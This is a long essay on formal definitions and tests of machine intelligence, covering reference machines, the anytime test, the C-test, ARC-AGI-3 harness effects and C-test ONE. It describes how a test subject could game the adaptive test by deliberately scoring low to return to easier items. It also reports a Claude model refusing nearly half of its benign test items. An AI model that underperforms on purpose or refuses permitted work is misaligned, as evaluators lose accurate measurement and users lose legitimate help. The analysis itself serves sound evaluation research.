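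Another of their theorems applies to agents that live for m steps. On a specially built machine, every policy gets the same score, which is also the highest. Each program on this machine begins with m extra bits that determine at which steps the two buttons swap places. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so for every environment that rewards the left button there is an equally weighted one that rewards the right. Choosing this machine therefore has the same effect as the equal average in the no-free-lunch theorems. The machine has to be built for a particular m, and the result fails for an agent that lives longer.

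Nobody would pick such machines by accident, and Leike and Hutter themselves consider them unnatural. Their theorems don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change the results much. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One suggestion is to pick a standard machine and accept another only if each can imitate the other with a short program. Somebody would still have to choose the standard, and the test may not exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one when ε is 0.01. The length of the program that the standard machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends mainly on the complexity of the standard machine and of the policy, so it is probably short for a policy as simple as doing nothing.

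Markus Müller tried to avoid this in 2010. He imagined machines imitating one another at random, with short imitation programs more likely than long ones, and looked for the share of time each machine would be imitated in the long run. The machines with the largest shares would have been the natural ones, but no stable shares exist.

Leike and Hutter show that no agent can be ranked above another without weights, if ranking A above B requires A to do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. When two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one agent's action forever and gives the other nothing, and another environment does the reverse, so each agent is better somewhere. A profile of all computable environments therefore never puts two minds in a clear order, though a profile of a few narrow abilities sometimes can.

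### Cutting off the simple environments

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already argued that the measure can be unbiased only with some restriction on the machine. He proposed counting only environments whose complexity is greater than some number L. If L is 10, the simplest environments left take 11 bits. There can be up to 2,048 programs of that length, and if most of them describe different environments, no single one has much influence. A heaven-and-hell environment described in one bit would not count.

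This protects against one environment with too much weight, but not against a large family of similar ones. Someone could fill the 2,048 places with near-copies of heaven and hell that differ only in a meaningless picture on the screen. The cutoff is even easier to defeat with Leike and Hutter's button-swapping machine, which has no programs of m bits or fewer. A cutoff at m removes nothing, so every agent still gets the same score.

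Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that a cutoff reduces the dependence on the machine, but they see no clear way to choose L. They also object that a cutoff removes the environments in which subjects of low ability could show what they can do, and that complex environments need longer testing. Making everything finite does not remove the need for weights either. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) adapted the measure to finite state machines, which have a limited number of internal states, and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version.

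Without a cutoff, very simple environments determine almost the whole score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less have about 95 per cent of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but the rest determine almost the whole score. Suppose the environments above k bits share a weight of 2^(-k). An agent that scores 1 in every environment up to 20 bits and 0 in the rest then gets 0.999999 overall. It beats an agent that scores 0.95 everywhere, but it is far from obvious that the first agent is more intelligent. Excluding environments with a complexity of L or less only moves the problem, because most of the remaining weight falls just above L.

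Hernández-Orallo and Dowe would give complex environments more weight, partly because complex environments contain simple ones. For example, if an agent's first button press decides which of two independent environments it enters, the combined environment is about as complex as the two together, but the agent only ever sees one of them. Similarly, if a complicated region opens only after one particular sequence of 20 presses of two buttons, an agent pressing at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. Testing agents in complex environments therefore also tests how they handle simple patterns, although the tester no longer controls which patterns they encounter.

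### Making the environments usable

To turn the definition into a test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace the infinite sum with a finite sample, and K with a version of Levin's *Kt* for environments. For an environment μ and n rounds, this measure is

Ktmax(μ, n) = min { l(p) + log(slowest response in n rounds) }

where p is a program for μ and l(p) is its length in bits. Where *Kt* counts the total running time, this measure counts only the slowest response. The limit of n rounds is necessary because some environments keep getting slower. If the response depends on whether the number of the round is prime, for example, the calculation takes longer and longer, and there is no slowest response.

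Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward is a problem when a test has a finite number of rounds. If an agent can earn at most 1 in total, its average over n rounds is at most 1/n, so every agent's average approaches zero as the test gets longer. The limit also favours agents that seek reward immediately. In the ball environment, seven eighths of the possible reward comes from the first three presses, so an agent that spends them exploring can hardly catch up.

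Leike and Hutter prove a result that shows later learning may count for little. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first ten moves carry 99.9 per cent of the value. If the environment can also respond to each move in only two ways, a table of 1,023 entries covers every situation that can arise before any of those ten moves. An agent that followed a table of AIXI's replies would score within a thousandth of AIXI, whatever it did from the eleventh move on. Such a table must exist, although there is no general method for working out its entries.

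Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore drop the limit on the total reward. They let each reward range from -1 to 1 and take the average per round. They also require environments to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of zero. The original ball environment is not balanced, because a random agent earns 1/3 there, the same as the robot that always presses the first button.

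In their balanced version, a white ball and a black ball are in different cells. Pressing the button for the white ball earns 1, for the black ball -1, and for the empty cell 0. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements, none with the black ball in the first cell.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always presses the first button | +1/2 |
| Always presses the second button | -1/4 |
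| Always presses the third button | -1/4 |
| Presses at random | 0 |
| Looks for the white ball and presses its button | +1 |

The environments must also be reward-sensitive, which means that at any point the agent must have at least two courses of action, each at most n steps long, that lead to different total rewards. This excludes environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does, and environments with dead ends. Draughts fails the condition because a player can reach positions in which every move loses. A tester could make it meet the condition by scoring a loss after 45 moves higher than a loss after 25. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered a stricter rule, that an agent must be able to recover from any mistake, but rejected it because real environments often don't allow this.

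Reward-sensitivity excludes heaven and hell because the agent's actions there make no difference after its first press. A builder could get around the condition with a hell in which rewards vary between -1 and -0.99. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that testers could require a minimum difference in reward, which would exclude this hell too.

The repairs make each environment a fairer test item, but they don't control the mixture of environments, so the choice of machine still determines which skills the test rewards overall. In the example with two balls, the robot that always presses the first button gets +1/2 without looking at anything, even though the environment is balanced and reward-sensitive. If a machine mostly generates environments like this one, the robot will do well on the whole test. If the machine treats the three cells alike, the robot's advantage will average out.

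### A test that can stop at any moment

Testers also have to decide how hard the environments should be and how long each should last, without knowing anything about the subject. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an adaptive test for this purpose. It begins at the lowest complexity, with one microsecond per environment. In each round the subject gets an environment that it has not seen before, with a complexity close to the current level ξ. If its average reward there is R, the level ξ and the time limit τ change as follows:

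ξ ← ξ + ξ·R/2

τ ← τ + τ/2

A subject at level 8 that earns the maximum reward of 1 moves up to level 12. If it then gets -0.5, it drops to level 9. When the environments at a level run out, the level rises by one. The final score is the average of all the rewards, so the tester can stop when time runs out and still have a result.

The time limit passes one second after about 34 rounds, which together take about two seconds. A person will have done nothing by then, while a fast program may have solved many environments. The test thus reaches a suitable pace for each subject, but the early zeros still count toward the score. If a subject gets zero in the first 34 rounds and averages 0.6 in the next 16, its score after 50 rounds, or about 21 minutes, is 0.19. A faster subject of equal skill would score higher. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe offer another version that counts actions instead of seconds.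 A subject that does badly on the timed version but well on this one is probably slow rather than unintelligent.

They also considered cheating. If every failure lowered the difficulty level by the same amount, a subject could score nearly 1 in an easy environment, deliberately score -0.01 in the next to return to an easy one, and repeat this for an average of about 0.5. Under their rule, a subject that has just scored 1 must score -2/3 to return to the previous level in one round, which cuts the average to about 0.17. This is still better than chance, but the easy environments eventually run out because none can be repeated.

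A more serious weakness is that the score is the average reward instead of the level reached. Suppose one subject does well up to complexity 5 and badly beyond it, and another does well up to complexity 50. The rule moves each subject towards the level where its reward is about zero, so most rounds of a long test take place there. If their results are steady, both averages approach zero, even though the second subject has mastered far harder environments. Adaptive tests for people avoid this by estimating ability from both the answers and the difficulty of the items.

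Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect instead that an able subject will always earn a little more than a random one, because complex environments contain simple patterns. Its level would then keep rising and its average would stay above zero. They acknowledge that nobody has yet confirmed this for their time-bounded measure of complexity, and the meaning of a long test depends on whether it is true.

### What the tester still has to choose

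The adaptive test still depends on a reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that the choice of machine matters less as the test includes more environments and more rounds in each. A larger sample does reduce chance errors, but if it is drawn using one machine, it only gives a more precise score relative to that machine. Using more complex environments may help, since a difference of a few bits matters less at 500 bits than at 5, but it doesn't guarantee that the 500-bit environments of two machines reward the same skills.

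In practice, testers would choose a type of environment instead of an abstract machine. One of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples is a grid of 9 by 9 cells in which two objects, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns. The subject earns more the closer it is to Good and the further it is from Evil. A subject in the same cell as Good and three cells from Evil earns 1 - 1/4, or 0.75. This is a reasonable test of following and avoiding moving things, and it suits subjects that are good at finding their way around.

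Even a familiar game's complexity depends on the language used to write its rules. Noughts and crosses takes about 40 rules in a language that programmers use for game-playing contests. Fewer rules would surely be enough, but finding the smallest number is hard even for this game, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest using the length of the existing description as a rough substitute. SuperARC, the recent metric for AI models based on compression and prediction, also depends on such a choice, because any measure of compression needs a rule for what counts as a short description.

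Social ability is also hard to test, because a randomly generated environment will almost never contain other intelligent beings, although people and chimpanzees evolved among them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose testing many agents alone and then putting some of similar ability into the subject's environment. The subject's score would then depend on which other agents the tester happened to have, which brings back something like a norm group.

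Hibbard has suggested another measure, in which agents play a prediction game against opponents. An agent is rated as more intelligent if it can beat opponents whose running times grow faster. This measure needs no weights for environments, but there are several ways to compare growth rates, and the choice among them is itself somewhat arbitrary.

A choice of machine still has advantages over a choice of norm group. We can write down a machine completely, and the machine doesn't change from one generation to the next. Anyone who suspects it of bias can repeat the calculation with another machine. In the example of the maze and the card game, A leads whenever the maze has more than about 54 per cent of their combined weight. A critic can then ask whether the maze deserves that much weight. It is much harder to find out how IQ test results would change if the publisher had chosen different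 tasks and tested a different 2,200 people.

But a publisher has a reason for choosing its norm group. Psychologists want to compare adults in the United States with one another, and they can check whether the scores predict how people do at school or work. A machine chosen for its mathematical simplicity has no such connection to what the tester wants to know. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. A tester could instead choose a machine that gives short descriptions to things common on Earth. The scores would probably predict more, but they would favour subjects that already know about Earth, and the test would no longer suit a computer of unknown origin.

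An explicit machine is therefore the better choice for comparing very different minds, because other people can examine it and try alternatives. But each machine gives its own scale, and changing the machine can reverse the ranking of A and B, not just change the units. A careful tester would choose several machines before seeing any subjects and claim only the rankings that hold on all of them, which may leave agents like A and B unranked.

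## Do tests derived from a definition rank minds correctly?

A tester who has chosen a reference machine can generate items, calculate their difficulty and score a subject before anyone else has taken the test. The test still needs validation, because the definition only determines what the score should be. The test itself uses a small sample of tasks, a computable substitute for an uncomputable measure of complexity, and a particular way of presenting the tasks, and each of these can move the score far from the correct value. Even an exact score might rank minds in an order that has little to do with intelligence.

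### The C-test and the Perl program

In 2007 *Universal Intelligence* described the C-test's definition of intelligence as the only formal one the paper's authors knew of that had produced a usable test. The test's series had complexities from 7 to 14. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain that those below 7 looked trivial to the designers and those above 14 looked very hard. Human judgement therefore set the ends of the scale, although a computer ordered the items between them.

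People solved fewer series as the complexity rose, and their scores correlated strongly with their results on some IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the experimental procedure amateur and admit that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ. Letter series are a standard type of IQ question, so the format alone would have produced some correlation. The trial is better evidence for the measure of difficulty, because the computer ranked the series without any data about people, and people then found them hard in roughly that order.

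Then Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program solved some of the high-complexity series and scored slightly above people overall. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo called this a "fatal torpedo" to their research plan. They thought the theory behind the items was still sound, but the test now looked easy to crack.

The program did continue the series, so its score correctly recorded what it did. But *Kt* measures the work of finding a rule for a solver that starts with only the reference machine. A series of complexity 14 takes such a solver about 2¹⁴, or 16,384, steps. A program that already contains thirty common patterns can find the right one in at most thirty attempts, because its programmers did the rest of the search beforehand. A trial on people could hardly have exposed this weakness, because no person's mind consists only of thirty patterns.

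### People and Q-learning on the same exercises

The anytime test of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe was meant to be much harder to crack, because the subject has to act and learn from rewards. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a simplified version, without the adaptive timing, in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). The subject moves between cells. Two other objects, Good and Evil, move in a repeating pattern and leave positive and negative rewards behind them. Nobody tells the subject which is which.

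The researchers generated twenty tests and gave each one to a person and to a learning algorithm. The people were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each test had seven exercises, in spaces of three to nine cells, that lasted from 20 to 80 moves each and 350 moves in total. The interface for people showed the cells as coloured squares and the objects as neutral symbols, because a suggestive symbol, such as a skull for Evil, would have revealed the answer.

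The algorithm was Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one entry for every action in every situation. After each move it changes the entry for what it has just done:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) - Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, and s′ the situation that follows. The researchers used α = 0.05 and γ = 0.35, rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 2, and set every entry to 2 at the start. After the best possible reward, an entry of 2 rises to 2.035, and after the worst it falls to 1.935. The algorithm favors the action with the highest entry, so even these small changes are enough to affect its choices. It has no other information, and what it learns about one situation doesn't help it in a similar one.

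| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (random play earns 0) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | -.26 | -.44 |

Q-learning scored slightly higher than people, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = .506). The published statistics imply a 95 per cent interval from about 0.09 in Q-learning's favour to about 0.05 in people's, so people could have a small lead on this test but not a large one.

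Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough. Some of their choices had favoured the algorithm. They had picked its two settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each on random environments, while the people had no such preparation. Q-learning improves with more moves, but they doubted that longer exercises would have helped people, who found the most complex patterns very difficult. They mainly suspected the mixture of environments. Simple patterns are common in it, and Good and Evil never react to the subject, so subjects have little opportunity to build on earlier knowledge or to deal with others. They wanted environments that reward both.

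A companion experiment, reported in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011), suggests a further explanation. It compared Q-learning with three programs that do not learn: one that moved at random, a "trivial follower" that stepped onto Good's cell whenever Good was next to it, and an "oracle" that had access to Good's next move. After 10,000 moves in one environment with eight cells, the random program averaged about 0, the follower close to 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. Across many environments, only Q-learning's rewards clearly fell as complexity rose.

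The measured complexity therefore made the exercises harder only for a subject that earned its rewards by learning the pattern, which the follower and the oracle did not need to do. If many of the twenty people chased Good once they had identified it, this would explain why their rewards depended less on complexity than Q-learning's did. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest another reason, that people carry over what they learned in one exercise to the next, while Q-learning starts afresh. Under either explanation, the exercises probably posed different problems for people and for Q-learning.

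### Sampling environments by writing random programs

Also in 2011, Shane Legg and Joel Veness tried to estimate universal intelligence itself. Their paper, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity by generating the environments as random programs. If a computer writes a program by tossing a coin for every bit, a particular program of 10 bits comes up once in 1,024 attempts, and one of 20 bits about once in a million. Simple environments therefore turn up more often without anyone having to weight them. The estimate is an ordinary average,

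Υ(π) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i V(π, p_i)

where p_1 to p_N are the sampled programs and V is the reward that the agent π earns in each. An environment that several programs describe will come up more often than its shortest program alone would imply, but the preference for simplicity remains.

Legg and Veness chose a tiny programming language with a handful of one-character instructions as their reference machine, and limited the running time. The artificial agents they tested ranked broadly as researchers would have predicted. An agent built to approximate AIXI did best, ahead of several versions of Q-learning, as well as a program that only tracks which action has earned the best rewards and an agent that acts at random.

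This result modestly supports the definition. Researchers know how these algorithms work and why one should usually beat another, so a test that ranked them in the wrong order would have looked flawed. But the winner was designed to approximate the agent that by definition gets the highest possible score, so its first place was not very surprising. No person or animal took the test, and one probably could not have given useful results in a reasonable time, because the environments print meaningless symbols and the agents need thousands of moves to learn anything.

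### Chollet's definition: efficiency in learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by performance alone, because a developer can buy performance with prior knowledge or with unlimited practice. This is exactly what happened with the Perl program. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. For a single task that the system masters, the core of his formula is

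GD/(P + E)

GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution the system could not have taken from the simplest rule that fits its training examples. P is the share of the solution it had at the start, and E is the relevant information in its experience, also measured in units of the whole solution. If GD is 0.4, a learner with P = 0.2 and E = 0.6 scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5. A learner that starts with the same knowledge but needs three times as much experience scores 0.4/(0.2 + 1.8), or 0.2. Chollet then averages the scores over tasks and ways of training, weighting each task by how much it matters.

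The formula gives the Perl program a low score, as it should. Its programmers supplied nearly the whole solution in advance, so its P is close to 1, and the series it solves require almost no generalisation. But all three quantities are defined in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so they can't be calculated exactly, and nobody knows how to measure P in a brain or a large neural network.

Chollet avoided this problem by holding prior knowledge fixed instead of measuring it. He accepted the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems, that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and chose the human range. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), assumes only the knowledge that psychologists think people have at birth or acquire very early: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of counting and geometry. In each puzzle, the subject sees a few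 pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC can compare a person and a program fairly, provided both have this knowledge and neither has practised much.

This gives up the aim of a universal test, because an octopus may lack some of the assumed knowledge and a computer of unknown origin may lack all of it. Holding experience fixed is also difficult in practice, since developers can train a model on any number of similar puzzles. Finally, Hernández-Orallo (2026) points out in *Artificiality's First Exam* that designers have made most ARC items by hand and judged their difficulty by how people do on them, so the formal definition plays no practical part in the test.

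### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the benchmark's earlier puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that people can solve every game. When it published ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so the scale still relies on a human sample.

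In September 2026 the Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model played the same games both times, but scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model, carries out its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. The first harness is the same for every company's models, while the second uses features OpenAI designed to manage what its model keeps in view during long tasks.

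Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule is to keep a subject's best result across interfaces, which makes 99.9 the right figure, provided the harness gives away none of the solution. A model that fails because it can no longer see its first thirty moves is like a person with poor eyesight and no glasses. The Foundation instead compares models by their results on the common harness. There is a good case for this too, because a company could gradually move more of the work of playing into its harness. But using the same harness does not make conditions equal for every model, any more than using the same maze makes them equal for a rat and a pigeon.

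The disagreement is partly about what counts as part of the mind being tested. A person's memory is inside the person, so testers don't have to decide whether to count it. For a language model, the part that decides what to remember may be a separate program, which a tester can count as an aid or as part of the mind. If it is an aid designed for long games, Chollet's formula would treat it as prior knowledge and give the model less credit for the same result. If it is part of the mind, the score of 62.7 per cent came from testing an incomplete mind. A definition that starts from an "agent" leaves this choice to the tester, and in this case it changed the score by 37 points.

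### Rating what each item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues described eighteen kinds of demand that a question can make, such as attention, logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or volume of work. They wrote a rubric for rating each demand from 0 to 5 or above, and used a language model, GPT-4o, to apply the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from twenty existing benchmarks. The ratings depend on the content of the questions, not on how many subjects pass them, so adding a new model does not change the ratings.

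Once the items have ratings, a tester can find a model's ability on each scale. On questions where logical reasoning is the main demand, for example, a model may pass 90 per cent at level 2, 50 per cent at level 3 and 15 per cent at level 4. Its ability on that scale is 3, the level at which it passes half. Fifteen language models were profiled this way. The ratings also showed that, in some benchmarks, questions meant to test reasoning often required a good deal of specialised knowledge.

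The main evidence for the scales is prediction. Given only the demands of a new question, a statistical model could predict with about 88 per cent accuracy whether GPT-4o or a large Llama model would answer it correctly. This figure should be compared with the model's pass rate, because always predicting success for a model that passes 80 per cent of questions would be right 80 per cent of the time. But the ratings also predicted better than several methods that work directly from the text of the question, particularly for types of question left out of the predictor's training. Most of the tests derived from a definition lack this kind of evidence, which Cronbach and Meehl would have asked for.

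The scales have no norm group, but they still depend on a human reference. People wrote the rubrics, and the levels of knowledge roughly follow a human education, from primary school to postgraduate study. That order suits people, who have to learn arithmetic before algebra, but a language model may correctly answer an obscure question about organic chemistry and get a child's puzzle wrong. The ratings also describe what a question demands from someone who solves it in the ordinary way. Repeating a long list backwards is hard on a person's memory, but it requires almost no memorization from a program that still has the list in its input. If the subjects had included chimpanzees, the researchers would probably have needed different rubrics. Still, the scales describe tasks in human terms that stay fixed from year to year, which makes them better than a population average for comparing one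 language model with the next.

### A language model as the reference machine

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo argued that any benchmark whose difficulty depends on people or current AI systems becomes circular or soon too easy. His new version of the C-test, C-test ONE, still uses series and *Kt* but replaces the abstract computer with a small language model. A "program" is now an English phrase, such as "first letters of the chemical symbols". Its length in bits is -log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the phrase, given the beginning of the series. Its running time is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, the model processes to reach its answer. A phrase with a probability of one in a million that takes 1,024 tokens has a *Kt* of about 20 + 10 = 30 bits.

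If the small model can continue the series without any phrase, only the running time counts, and such items usually score around 10 bits. The initials of the days of the week are therefore easy on this scale, as they are for most people who speak English. The original C-test could not account for such knowledge. But Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the new scale depends on what a language model has learned from mostly English and Western text.

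A larger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented 151 series. It could reproduce 107 of them consistently from their own descriptions, and 71 of those had no rival explanation of similar complexity. The small model, Qwen3-14B, could continue 51 correctly when given a description or hint. A weak machine can certify questions that no existing system can answer because it only has to apply the rule, not discover it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models that took the test, the fitted chance of success drops below a third at about 190 bits, while the hardest certified item has 380.

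Success fell as *Kt* rose, with a rank correlation of -.79. Counting the characters in a description of the rule gave -.70, so the theory improved the ordering, but not by much. The models' abilities had a rank correlation of .76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers ten of them. This is encouraging, but the index is one of the population averages that the scale is meant to replace. Both measures could also be tracking how much computing went into each model, an objection that Sühr and colleagues raised against IntelliBench.

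The new test also provides rare data on how much the choice of reference machine matters. Hernández-Orallo repeated the calculations with two other small models, and the three rankings of the twelve examinees had correlations between .92 and .99, so the choice made little difference for these subjects. But all three machines and all the examinees are language models, so the result doesn't show that rankings would agree for other kinds of machine or examinee.

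Hernández-Orallo also tested two of the reference machines as subjects, on 28 items that both could certify. Each machine's own values of *Kt* predicted its successes better than the other machine's values did, with a correlation stronger by 0.18 for one machine and 0.07 for the other. The two sets of values did about equally well for the twelve ordinary examinees. The items were few and mostly easy, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but he concludes that a reference machine should never take its own test. A scale built on a language model may likewise suit other language models better than it suits people, and no people have taken C-test ONE.

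The interface affected the results here too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts, perhaps because its safety filters flagged the cryptic series as an attack. The Claude models refused mainly the harder items, so Fable's average on the attempts it answered cannot be compared with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused nothing. Fable got on average 86 per cent of the way through the required terms before its first mistake, and Sol 66 per cent. Hernández-Orallo used a version of Fable that hands refused requests to another model, and counted any remaining refusals as failures. Fable then came fifth of the twelve, with a score that partly reflects the other model's answers.

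Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues derived SuperARC from the same theory but made the opposite choice about knowledge. The test relies mostly on strings of zeros and ones, where knowing about chemistry or weekdays doesn't help. Hernández-Orallo objects that many of the strings allow rival continuations and that the test treats shared culture as contamination. Data could settle the first objection, which concerns the quality of the items, but not the second. The theory works equally well whether complexity is measured without background knowledge, K(x), or given that knowledge, K(x | y), and it doesn't determine whether knowing a lot is part of being intelligent.

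### Who decides that a ranking is wrong?

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded from their results that something was wrong with the test, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university lecturer. They gave as a reason that "we do not consider Q-learning very intelligent". *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a thesis from the same project, makes this standard explicit, since one of its aims was to check whether the measured difference between the subjects matched the real difference the researchers expected. But researchers who reject every test that contradicts their expectations can't learn from any test that those expectations are mistaken.

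Part of their complaint doesn't depend on any opinion about who is more intelligent. The test was meant to estimate average success over an enormous class of environments, and seven exercises with cyclical patterns may not do that well. A tester could test Q-learning in environments for which nobody had tuned its settings, let Good and Evil react to the subject, or generate the environments in another language. If Q-learning then fell far behind people, that would show that the first result was a poor estimate of intelligence as defined, not that the definition was wrong.

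Suppose instead that Q-learning matched people however large and varied the sample became. We could then call the ranking wrong only by saying that the definition had missed what we mean by intelligence. That would rely on our earlier judgement that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, but strong evidence supports that judgement. People learn languages, repair engines and find their way around strange cities, while Q-learning has to fill in a new table for every new set of situations. This evidence is also a record of success and failure across many environments, and it is far longer than the test's 350 moves between coloured squares.

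Other judgements rest on much less evidence, such as the old belief that pigeons were poor at the rats' maze. The people who judge intelligence also belong to one of the groups being compared, and they may keep the tasks that people do well. Designers who select games by testing them on people will end up with games that people can solve, so the human score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is partly a result of the selection. Hernández-Orallo (2020) argued that machines should replace people as both the standard of comparison and the judges when machine intelligence is measured. This would remove the bias towards people, but the two reference machines in C-test ONE show how easily another bias can replace it.

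People should trust a definition of intelligence over their own judgement once it has earned that trust, as they came to trust thermometers over their own sense of heat. Its tests would first have to rank the obvious cases correctly and give the same ranking when the reference machine or the interface changes. Their scores would then have to predict success on new tasks better than human judges do.

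Suppose that experts consider model A more intelligent than model B, but a test derived from a definition of intelligence ranks B higher. The experts and the test's supporters together choose fifty unfamiliar tasks before seeing any results. If B solves 35 and A solves 20, the gap is about three standard errors, and the experts should start to doubt their opinion. If this happens with many pairs of models, they should trust the test over their opinion, even when they can't see what misled them. If A wins, the definition has failed a fair trial.

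The trial works only if both sides accept the fifty tasks as a fair sample of what intelligence is for. Otherwise the losing side can blame the selection, and by the no-free-lunch theorems some other selection would have reversed the result. Two people can agree about every score and still rank the same two minds differently if one thinks intelligence is mostly social skill and the other thinks it is mostly abstract reasoning. Measurement can't settle that disagreement, but a definition would require each of them to write down how much weight they give each skill.

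Hardly anyone has a well-founded opinion about whether a chimpanzee or a language model is more intelligent. A definition that ranked them would therefore contradict few such opinions, but testers would also have no obvious answer to check it against. They would first have to try the definition where the right order is reasonably clear, for instance on children of different ages or on copies of one model that differ only in training time.
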